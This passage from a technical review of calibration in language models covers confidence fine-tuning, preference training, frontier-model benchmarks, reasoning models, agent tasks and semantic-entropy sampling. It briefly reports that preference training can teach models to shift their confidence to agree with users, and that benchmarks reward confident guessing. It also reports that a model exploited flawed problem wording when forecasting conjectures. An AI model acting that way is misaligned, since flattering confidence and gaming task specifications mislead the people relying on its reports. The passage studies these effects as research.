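As a remedy, Kapoor and colleagues trained a model to judge its own answers. They collected about 20,000 of its answers to questions from 16 public datasets and marked each one right or wrong. They then gave the model each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, with "no" and "yes" as the options. Training minimised the negative log of the probability the model gave to the option that matched the mark. This penalty is smallest on average when the probability of "yes" equals the chance that the answer is right.

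They compared three ways of doing this. The simplest, a probe, trains a small separate network on the model's internal features and leaves the model unchanged. The other two use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. One puts a small network on top, and the other asks the yes-or-no question in words. LoRA with the worded question worked best on open-ended questions, where the probe was not enough.

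To stop the model drifting during fine-tuning, the researchers added a penalty for changing the probabilities it gave to its original answers. Average ECE over six models was 0.299 without the penalty and 0.108 with it, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.702 to 0.716. Fine-tuning for confidence can therefore produce a badly calibrated model if done carelessly.

Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to outperform both prompting and sampling, and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Each full training run used four graphics processors and took about one to three GPU-days (a GPU-day is one processor running for one day). The trained model can rate an answer in a single pass, without generating and comparing ten samples.

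Fine-tuning helped less on multiple-choice questions. In the workshop paper, prompting the instruction-trained LLaMA-2 7B to judge its answers gave an ECE of 0.153, and fine-tuning lowered this to 0.121. Fitting a temperature on MMLU questions did almost as well, at 0.125. But fine-tuning needed no MMLU questions in its training data, so it is more useful to someone who doesn't know in advance what people will ask.

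### How far the training carries over

The fine-tuning data contained almost no social science, yet the models' confidence estimates were about as good on MMLU's social science questions as on its other questions. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often beat the prompted baseline on open-ended ones, although transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice questions was easier. The trained models also gave lower confidence on questions with no known answer.

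To test what the models had learned, Kapoor and colleagues then replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks. A model trained on this data could learn only which kinds of question tend to be answered wrongly. It performed about as well as a probe, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. Part of the trained confidence is therefore an estimate of how hard a question is. Such an estimate is useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, but it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

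A model can also learn to rate another model's answers. Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did after the same kind of training. This counts against Kadavath and colleagues' suggestion that a model's confidence depends on special knowledge of itself. It also means that someone who uses a closed model could train an open one to rate the closed model's answers, given enough graded examples.

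Code was a harder test because the training data contained none. The researchers gave three models 62 easy programming problems and checked each solution by running it.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE, prompted | ECE, fine-tuned | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

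Discrimination improved in all three models, though LLaMA-2's AUROC is based on only two correct solutions. Calibration improved in only one model, and its remaining error of 0.214 is far too large for a high-stakes threshold. Anyone who moves a fine-tuned model to a new kind of task would need to test its calibration again.

### The study with 181 people

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether people use better confidence scores. They recruited 181 people online, about 20 for each version of the study, and gave each person 60 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer science, American foreign policy and elementary maths. Some worked alone, while others saw a language model's answer, either on its own or with a confidence score that came from a prompt, fine-tuning or a random number generator.

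In the main results, which used answers from Mistral 7B Instruct, people agreed with the model more often when the fine-tuned confidence was high than when it was low. They largely ignored the random numbers. The prompted confidences were so close to one another that they gave people little useful information.

Better confidence estimates did not clearly lead to better decisions. Average accuracy was about the same whichever estimates people saw, and the people who had been doing worst benefited most. The researchers called the study preliminary. Participants learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could judge the model's reliability without looking at its confidence. Patients and loan officers rarely get feedback that quickly.

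The participants' comments also show how people choose thresholds when little is at stake. One agreed almost automatically with any answer above 45%. That threshold would make sense under the act-or-review rule only if a review were more than half as bad as an error.

### What would hold for any model

The third premise depends most on which models were tested. The trend in ECE was flat across models that got roughly 35 to 50% of the questions right, but it cannot stay flat indefinitely as accuracy rises. A model that states 100% confidence every time, as GPT-4 did on school maths, has an ECE of exactly 1 minus its accuracy. An overconfident model cannot have a higher ECE than that, so its ECE must shrink as its accuracy nears 100%, even if it still cannot recognise its mistakes.

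AUROC has no such built-in improvement, so its slow rise is the more worrying half of the evidence. But a trend among a few open models from 2023 and 2024 is weak evidence about newer, much stronger models, which have to be measured directly.

The second premise holds only if imitation shapes a model's stated confidence. This describes a base model fairly well, but companies train their assistants further, and the effect on confidence depends on what that training rewards.

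### How preference training can damage calibration

In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of replies, and the model being trained learns to produce the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict those preferences, then uses its predictions as a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without the separate model.

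The best-known evidence that later training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They show the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D on part of MMLU. Before the later training, these probabilities closely matched the share of answers that were right. Afterwards the match was significantly worse. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so GPT-4 had not become less able. The plots are more than three years old, and they show token probabilities, so they don't measure how well GPT-4 stated its confidence.

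A calculation shows why a reward can have this effect. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and the model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it gives A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so the model does best by always giving A. The −log p penalty used in pre-training would instead lead the model to p = 0.7.

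Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe a similar effect, preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a trained model may favour it much more strongly than 70 to 30. They argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is right. In four open models, ECE after preference training was between 0.142 and 0.201. Temperature scaling cut it to between 0.060 and 0.113, which suggests that much of the error came from wrongly scaled confidence. Light fine-tuning on questions with known answers cut it to between 0.024 and 0.065.

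Xiao and colleagues chose those four models because they were notably miscalibrated, and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent, so their figures are not typical of all models. *DiCal* (2026), however, reports that Llama-3.1-8B is well calibrated on MMLU after pre-training, but that several further-trained versions are significantly overconfident.

Two comparisons help separate the effects of preference training from those of other training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral 7B model and a version trained to copy good replies were better calibrated than one that had also gone through DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on Qwen3-4B using identical data. Copying the right answers gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. The rejected reply in each DPO pair was a random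 wrong label or an empty string, so the comparison tested the training method, not real human preferences.

Training a model to copy good replies can also harm calibration. In the workshop paper, Kapoor and colleagues found that instruction training raised the ECE of LLaMA-2 7B's token probabilities from 0.138 to 0.227. They warned that the two values are hard to compare because accuracy also rose, from 31% to 49%.

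This evidence concerns the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, and repeated sampling draws on those same probabilities. If training raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.7 to nearly 1, ten samples will agree on it. Preference training can therefore harm the calibration of sampling at least as directly as that of stated confidence. This may also explain why Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidences were better calibrated than those derived from ten samples.

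Developers' tests can add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right then scores better on average than admitting ignorance, so training for a high score rewards confident guessing. They also warn that preference training can teach a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user.

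### Training that rewards honest probabilities

The same reasoning shows how training could make the second premise false. Reinforcement learning can penalize a model by the Brier score of the probability it states with each answer. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model does best, for any given answer, by stating its true chance of being right. The model would no longer be copying the confidence of human writers, because its stated probabilities would be scored against the results.

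Kapoor and colleagues note that preference training could improve calibration if it penalised poor calibration, which would amount to training on graded answers. Their argument against prompting therefore applies to models that haven't been trained to be calibrated. If a developer has done that training before release, a user may only need to prompt the model.

The user usually can't tell whether the developer has done so, since developers rarely publish calibration results. Differences in developers' training in this respect could explain the wide spread that ffrench-Constant and colleagues found among newer models, though they did not test that explanation. Even a model trained to state honest probabilities learns them on questions whose answers someone could mark, and the coding results show that calibration can carry over poorly to a kind of task missing from the training.

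## How good the stated confidence of frontier models is

Kapoor and colleagues drew their 2024 conclusion from open models that got at most about half of their questions right. Tests show that this conclusion does not hold for all newer, stronger models. On short multiple-choice questions, the best models' stated confidence now differs from their accuracy by about 7 to 9 percentage points on average. Other models from the same companies are still badly overconfident, and a model that is well calibrated on one kind of task can be poorly calibrated on another.

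### Fifteen models on private questions

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues, including Sanyam Kapoor, the lead author of the 2024 paper, published ConfidenceBench. It has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, which the researchers keep private so that no model can learn the answers in training. Fifty involve tracking objects in space, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in its bottom after someone turns the mug over. Fifty are calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong option. Fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The last fifty ask about facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day.

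The models had to answer with a letter and their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and were told that 25 means a random guess among the four options. Each model took the test three times. A refusal counted as a random answer with 25% confidence. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question.

| | Right | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with one fixed confidence |
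|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last column is the Brier score that each model and the volunteer would have got by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, which equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score because Gemini got more questions right, but Claude's confidence was more informative, improving its score by 0.079 over the last column, compared with 0.040 for Gemini. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative, with an improvement of 0.103.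 Both models scored better than the volunteer, but the differences were smaller than the variation in each model's own score between runs.

Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guessing with 25% confidence, but a well-calibrated model can do that too. A model that gets half its questions right and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25. Random guessing scores better because most guesses are wrong, which makes the results easier to predict. Compared with giving one fixed confidence for every question, the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did add information, with Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring 0.227 against 0.239. The stated confidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 added none, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better with a fixed confidence.

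In these results, more accurate models tended to have lower ECE. The four models that got more than 75% right had ECEs between 0.067 and 0.086, while the six that got less than 70% right had ECEs between 0.096 and 0.344. Kapoor and colleagues found no such tendency in 2024.

The mix of questions probably makes the better models look better than they are. They can gain a lot just by giving low confidence to a guess about a kiosk's colour and high confidence to a calculation. A hospital's questions look much more alike, so it is harder to tell the safe answers from the unsafe ones. The "unknowable" questions were also partly guessable. Strong models gave 25% confidence on them but were right far more often, perhaps because the wrong options gave clues. The 200 multiple-choice questions, all in English, are too few to show whether answers given 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, and outsiders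 cannot inspect the questions for mistakes.

Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same family. Newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, behind both Gemini 2.5 models. Its stated confidences clustered near 25% or between 80 and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions.

All fifteen models now have successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both date from September, and Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 have followed. Flash-Lite's result is a good reason not to assume that a newer model has the same calibration as its predecessor.

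### Harder questions bring more overconfidence

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

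Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built one in which only difficulty changes. They gave models a person's sex and current age, and asked them to predict the age at death and the probability that the prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities come from US government life tables. For the 1-year margin, models stated 34.2% on average when the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The true probability therefore rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest version to the easiest, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

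Confidence that varies less than accuracy will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have documented in people since the 1970s. Someone who tests a model's stated confidence on routine cases and then relies on it for difficult ones will therefore trust it too much.

Newer models are similarly overconfident on hard material. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that all eight models tested were overconfident on a demanding set of exam questions that include images. Claude Sonnet 5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.108, and the worst model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 59.6 points.

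Mathematical proofs allow a stricter test because a program can check every step. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models 200 chains of equations with missing stretches that averaged about twelve steps. The models had to fill each gap, or declare it impossible to fill, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to probabilities of 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95%.

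GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.12, Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13, and every other model was above 0.2. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro filled 62% of gaps correctly, the second-highest share, but had an ECE of 0.27, while Claude Opus 4.5 filled only 41% correctly. GPT-5.2 did best at the top rating, which matters most for acting without review. Its accuracy there was within one percentage point of 95%, but at one of its other ratings it was off by 50 points. These errors depend partly on how the researchers converted ratings to percentages, because the prompt described a 5 as perfect confidence but they counted it as 95%.

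Some weaker models stated high confidence when they wrongly declared a problem impossible. DeepSeek-V3 declared 156 of the 200 gaps impossible to fill, although only seven were, and its median confidence when it was wrong about this was 4 out of 5. It often gave the complexity of the problem as the reason. A user would be mistaken to treat "this cannot be done" as a cautious answer here.

### What longer reasoning changes

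Many recent models write a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they try alternatives and go back over earlier steps. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six such reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning versions had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The paper lists identical figures for two of the six models on every question set, so one set may be a copying error and the number of independent comparisons smaller.)

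On trivia, Qwen2.5-32B and a reasoning model derived from it both got about 72% of questions right, but the reasoning model was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.042 compared with 0.129. Qwen2.5-32B gave 85% or 95% confidence to more than 80% of its answers, while the reasoning model used more of the confidence scale.

To find out which part of the reasoning was responsible, the researchers had another model edit the chains of thought, then asked for the answer and confidence again. Cutting the alternatives and backtracking, so that only the steps leading to the answer remained, raised ECE on trivia from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing the model's assessment of its own confidence made much less difference. Removing words such as "maybe" made the model overconfident, with an ECE of 0.109, but raised AUROC to 0.837 because the model then gave 95% confidence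 mostly to right answers and 65% mostly to wrong ones.

Prompting can give an ordinary model part of this benefit. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of slow reasoning before the question, the ordinary GLM-4 model's ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Xiong and colleagues got a much smaller gain in 2023 by asking for step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that how a model reasons matters more than whether it reasons.

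Making a model think for longer is a less reliable way to improve its stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of a chain of thought to force the model to continue, and found no consistent improvement. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The difference between standard and high is smaller than the variation between runs, so the extra computation produced no measurable improvement.

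*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) argues that too much reasoning makes calibration worse. In its main test, however, models had to predict the confidence labels attached to statements about climate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at its best reasoning budget, predicted 45% of the labels correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search predicted 89%. This shows the value of looking things up, but is weaker evidence of how well a model can judge whether its own answer is right.

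The benefit of reasoning also varies by subject. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning, and with that version after further reinforcement learning.

| Questions | Measure | Ordinary | Copied reasoning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | ECE | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
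| Competition maths | AUROC | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.928 |
| Graduate-level, many subjects | ECE | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 |
| Graduate-level, many subjects | AUROC | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Short factual questions | ECE | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| Short factual questions | AUROC | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.615 |

In competition maths, the reasoning models became much better at recognising their own mistakes, probably because checking a calculation can expose an error. On the graduate-level questions, ECE fell mainly because accuracy rose from 31% to 50%, and AUROC hardly changed. On short factual questions, reasoning did not help, probably because it cannot correct a fact the model learned wrongly.

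The reasoning versions also declined far fewer questions. Across two factual sets, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined 2,492 questions, while the two reasoning versions declined 76 and 63. Zeng and colleagues left declined questions out of their calibration scores, which makes the ECE comparison somewhat unfair to the reasoning versions, because they were also scored on many questions that the ordinary model had skipped. The drop in declined questions is still a loss for a hospital or a bank, which can pass a case to a person when the model answers "I don't know", without having to set a confidence threshold.

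The life-expectancy test gives the clearest evidence that reasoning models adjust their confidence better to difficulty. Michael and colleagues found that five reasoning models were about as accurate as six ordinary ones (54% and 53%) but had a lower average ECE (0.037 compared with 0.150). When a question became 10 points harder, overconfidence grew by about 2 points in the reasoning models and 7 in the others. Some of this difference may be due to model size and age, since the ordinary group included small and older models.

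### Agents that look for their own evidence

In most of these tests, the model got all its information in the question. But businesses increasingly use models as agents, which search files and run programs over many steps before they answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on 41 questions about an invented set of finance and insurance documents. A typical question requires finding which version of an investment mandate was in force on a certain date, the limit it sets, and the fund's value in a monthly report. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder, and three times with all the documents in it.

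The two models that Sánchez examined most closely behaved very differently. The table applies the act-or-review rule to them with a threshold of 90%, where one error is as bad as ten reviews. Losses are measured in reviews, so each error counts as ten.

| Model and folder | Answers at 90% or more | Mean confidence of these | Right | Loss | Loss if all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% | 76 | 123 |
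| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 127 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% | 210 | 123 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 225 | 123 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 98%, so a user who relied on it would act on almost all the answers without checking them and lose far more than by checking everything. Relying on Claude Fable 5's confidence saved work when the folder held only relevant documents. It saved nothing with the full folder, because the accuracy of high-confidence answers fell by six points while their stated confidence fell by only one.

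Sánchez calls Claude Fable 5 close to calibrated, but this is true only of answers it gave with at least 90% confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 80 to 89% were right 65% of the time with either folder. This figure is rough, because there were only 20 such answers with one folder and 26 with the other, but a user who accepted answers at 80% confidence or above would have relied on them.

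With the full folder, an agent could also use up its search budget and have to answer with what it had found. GPT-5.6 Sol did this 25 times and got 44% of those answers right. Only five of its 123 answers had a stated confidence below 90%, so at least 20 of those 25 were at 90% or more. The software running the agent can detect when the budget has run out, so it could automatically send those answers to a reviewer. This would catch many errors that the model made with high stated confidence.

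The marking probably exaggerates all of these losses, because it counted some right answers as wrong when a date or an amount was in an unexpected form. A more tolerant rule changed 46 marks across the six models, all from wrong to right. One such correction would make acting the better choice for Claude Fable 5 with the full folder. For GPT-5.6 Sol with the relevant documents, at least nine of its 21 errors would have to be marking mistakes before acting gave a smaller loss than reviewing everything. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers to questions on the full folder had a confidence of 80 or more. Under Sánchez's provisional corrected marking, this falls to about half.

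### Forecasting success before trying

An agent may also have to say whether it can do a task before it starts, which is a different judgement because there is no answer yet to inspect. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this on unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them until the start of September, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

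The researchers removed 13 entries. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, three were not clear true-or-false statements, and two were missing a condition in their wording, which the model had exploited. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 open conjectures in three weeks, with proofs checked by computer. Its mean stated probability was 0.617, which implied about 54 solutions, but its success rate was 0.103. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351.

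The way the problems were chosen affects these figures. Every forecast had to be at least 0.50, so with a success rate of 0.103, the ECE could not have been lower than 0.397. About three quarters of the error therefore comes from listing the problems at all. The request for 100 problems may have contributed, since a model that follows instructions will tend to fill a list even if it runs out of good candidates.

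Choosing the problems the model rated highest also favours those it overrated. Suppose its estimates are too high for some open problems and too low for others, but right on average. The problems it rates above 50% will then include many that it overrated and few that it underrated, because most of those fall below the cut. The model is still miscalibrated on these problems, because a calibrated forecaster would solve half of the problems it rated at 50%, however it had picked them. But the study measured only the top of the scale, and the model's estimates may have been accurate for the problems left out.

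The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher, and 5 of the other 70. This evidence is thin because five of the nine successes came from two groups of related problems solved by the same argument. The one problem rated at 0.90 remained unsolved. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly treated a plausible first step as a complete proof.

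The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 16 points when GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about documents and 51 points when the Ultra version predicted whether it could prove conjectures. The conjectures were also much harder, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from forecasting. A mathematician who follows an overconfident forecast loses only computing time, because a program can check the finished proof. An agent might also use such a forecast to decide whether to handle an insurance claim itself or pass it to a colleague. No comparable check exists for that outcome, and it is more useful to measure the agent's confidence after it has done the work.

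## Measuring uncertainty by repeated sampling, and what it costs

A user who doesn't trust a model's stated confidence can instead ask the same question several times and check how often the answers agree. Agreement is easy to count when every answer is an option letter or a whole number. With free-text answers, the user first has to group the replies by meaning, because two replies can agree but share almost no words.

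### From ten answers to a score

Suppose a user asks a model ten times which antibiotic a particular clinical trial tested. Six replies name amoxicillin, three name doxycycline and one names azithromycin. The most common answer has an agreement of 0.6.

Agreement ignores how the other four replies divide. They could all name the same rival drug or name four different ones, and the agreement would still be 0.6. Semantic entropy takes every group into account. If p(c) is the share of replies with meaning c, then

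semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the groups

For groups of six, three and one, the entropy is 0.3065 + 0.3612 + 0.2303 = 0.898 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Ten matching replies would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.303. Entropy can also distinguish cases with the same agreement: a split of six and four gives 0.673, while six matching replies and four that all differ give 1.228.

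Entropy is not a probability, so 0.898 can't be compared with a threshold of 0.99 until someone has graded answers to measure how often replies with that entropy are right. Entropy is also calculated for each question rather than each answer, so the amoxicillin and doxycycline replies share an entropy of 0.898 although their agreements are 0.6 and 0.3.

The difficult step is deciding which replies mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, groups two replies together if each entails the other, meaning that a reader who accepts either one must accept the other. A small language model trained to recognise entailment checks for this. It is given the question with each reply, because "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" only when read as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

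In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, and the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over exact wordings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings falls to 0.33 because the two Paris answers are grouped together.

Ten replies make 45 pairs, so testing every pair in both directions takes 90 checks. Comparing each new reply with one member of each group found so far is enough, because two replies that mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other. In the antibiotic example, this means testing 12 to 22 pairs, depending on the order of the replies, which takes at most 44 checks.

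Kuhn and colleagues weighted each reply by the probability the model had given it, which users of closed models often can't see. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also tested a version that counts replies without weighting them, as in the antibiotic example, and found that it worked about as well. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True) with worked examples in the prompt. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now several generations old.

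The entailment test makes mistakes. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on another set of questions. It can also be stricter than the question requires. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some replies said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The year doesn't imply the full date, so the test put the replies in separate groups, and the model looked uncertain even though both answers were correct. The same strictness would be useful for a question about a prescription, where "500 mg" and "500 mg twice a day" are different instructions. Users therefore have to choose how finely to group answers, and they should check some of the groups before relying on the score.

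### The model's spread and the truth

Agreement and entropy both measure how much a model's answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the correct mutation of the KRAS protein in some runs and a neighbouring mutation in others. Sampling reveals this variation but misses an error that the model repeats in every sample. An agreement of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the answer has a 60% chance of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement and the chance of being right often match in base models, but preference training can make them differ.

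Ten samples give only a rough estimate even of the spread in a model's answers. If a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time in the long run, the standard error of that answer's share among ten samples is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 0.155, so the measured agreement could easily fall anywhere between about 0.45 and 0.75. Twenty samples reduce the standard error only to 0.11.

Ten matching replies are weak evidence that a model almost always gives the same answer. A model that departs from its usual answer in one run out of ten, on average, gives ten matching replies 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To be 95% confident that a model departs less than once in a thousand runs, a user would need about 3,000 matching samples. So sampling can't directly support a threshold such as 0.999 at a reasonable cost. The user needs graded answers to measure how often unanimous answers are right.

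The result also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1, the model draws each token with the probability it computed. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely. Suppose two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. At 0.5 these become 0.69 and 0.31, and at 0.1 they become 0.98 and 0.02. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token. Unless small numerical differences between runs change the output, ten samples will be identical, and agreement will be 1 whether the model's probabilities strongly favoured one answer or were almost evenly split.

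A system can measure uncertainty by sampling and still give the user a steady answer. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, generated the answer at temperature 0.1 and drew 32 more samples at temperature 1 to measure the spread. Very high temperatures can lower accuracy. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that when changing the temperature improved GPT-3.5's AUROC, its accuracy fell. An uncertainty threshold set at one temperature won't carry over to another.

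The samples also have to be independent. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes the right conditions as separate calls to a fixed model, with no memory of earlier calls and a temperature above zero. Asking "are you sure?" ten times in one conversation doesn't give independent samples, because earlier replies can influence later ones. If the samples have a correlation of ρ, K of them are equivalent to only about K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, ten samples are equivalent to about five.

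### Questions with several right answers

Low agreement normally suggests that the model is guessing, but it can also mean that the question has more than one right answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* with two questions, each of which the model answers correctly in 18 of 20 samples. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, it says acetaminophen 18 times, for an agreement of 0.9. When asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it says acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times, so acetaminophen gets an agreement of only 0.3.

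To measure the effect, they wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers, keeping the subject and form of the question the same. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-70B.

| | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Agreement | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8% | 45.2% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |

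Agreement among sampled answers was 3 points above accuracy when a question had one right answer, but 26 points below when it had six. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because acetaminophen and ibuprofen are different answers even when both are correct. Stated confidence hardly changed with the number of right answers, but it was far too high throughout.

Agreement fell by 15.4 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 5.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model having learned more of the right answers. If they are correct, the problem may well be worse in today's models, which have learned still more.

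This kind of mistake is the safer one, since it sends good answers to review instead of letting bad ones through. But it distorts the ranking when a clinic or a bank handles a mixture of questions, because a sound answer to an open question ranks below a shaky answer to a narrow one. Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the different sampled answers instead of taking the share of one. This needs token probabilities, and the total could also be high when the samples are split between a right answer and a wrong one. Where possible, it is simpler to word the question so that only one answer is right.

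### Changing the wording between samples

A model's answers can shift when a question is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same, and repeatedly sampling one prompt can't reveal this. Cox and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 answer several paraphrases of each question. One paraphrase of "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" was "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They kept the total number of samples fixed and varied only the number of wordings they were split across. The table shows how well semantic entropy then separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia and on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

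| Wordings × samples of each | Total samples | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 6 | 0.756 | 0.602 |
| 6 × 1 | 6 | 0.803 | 0.620 |
| 1 × 12 | 12 | 0.801 | 0.611 |
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 0.831 | 0.624 |
| 6 × 2 | 12 | 0.820 | 0.633 |

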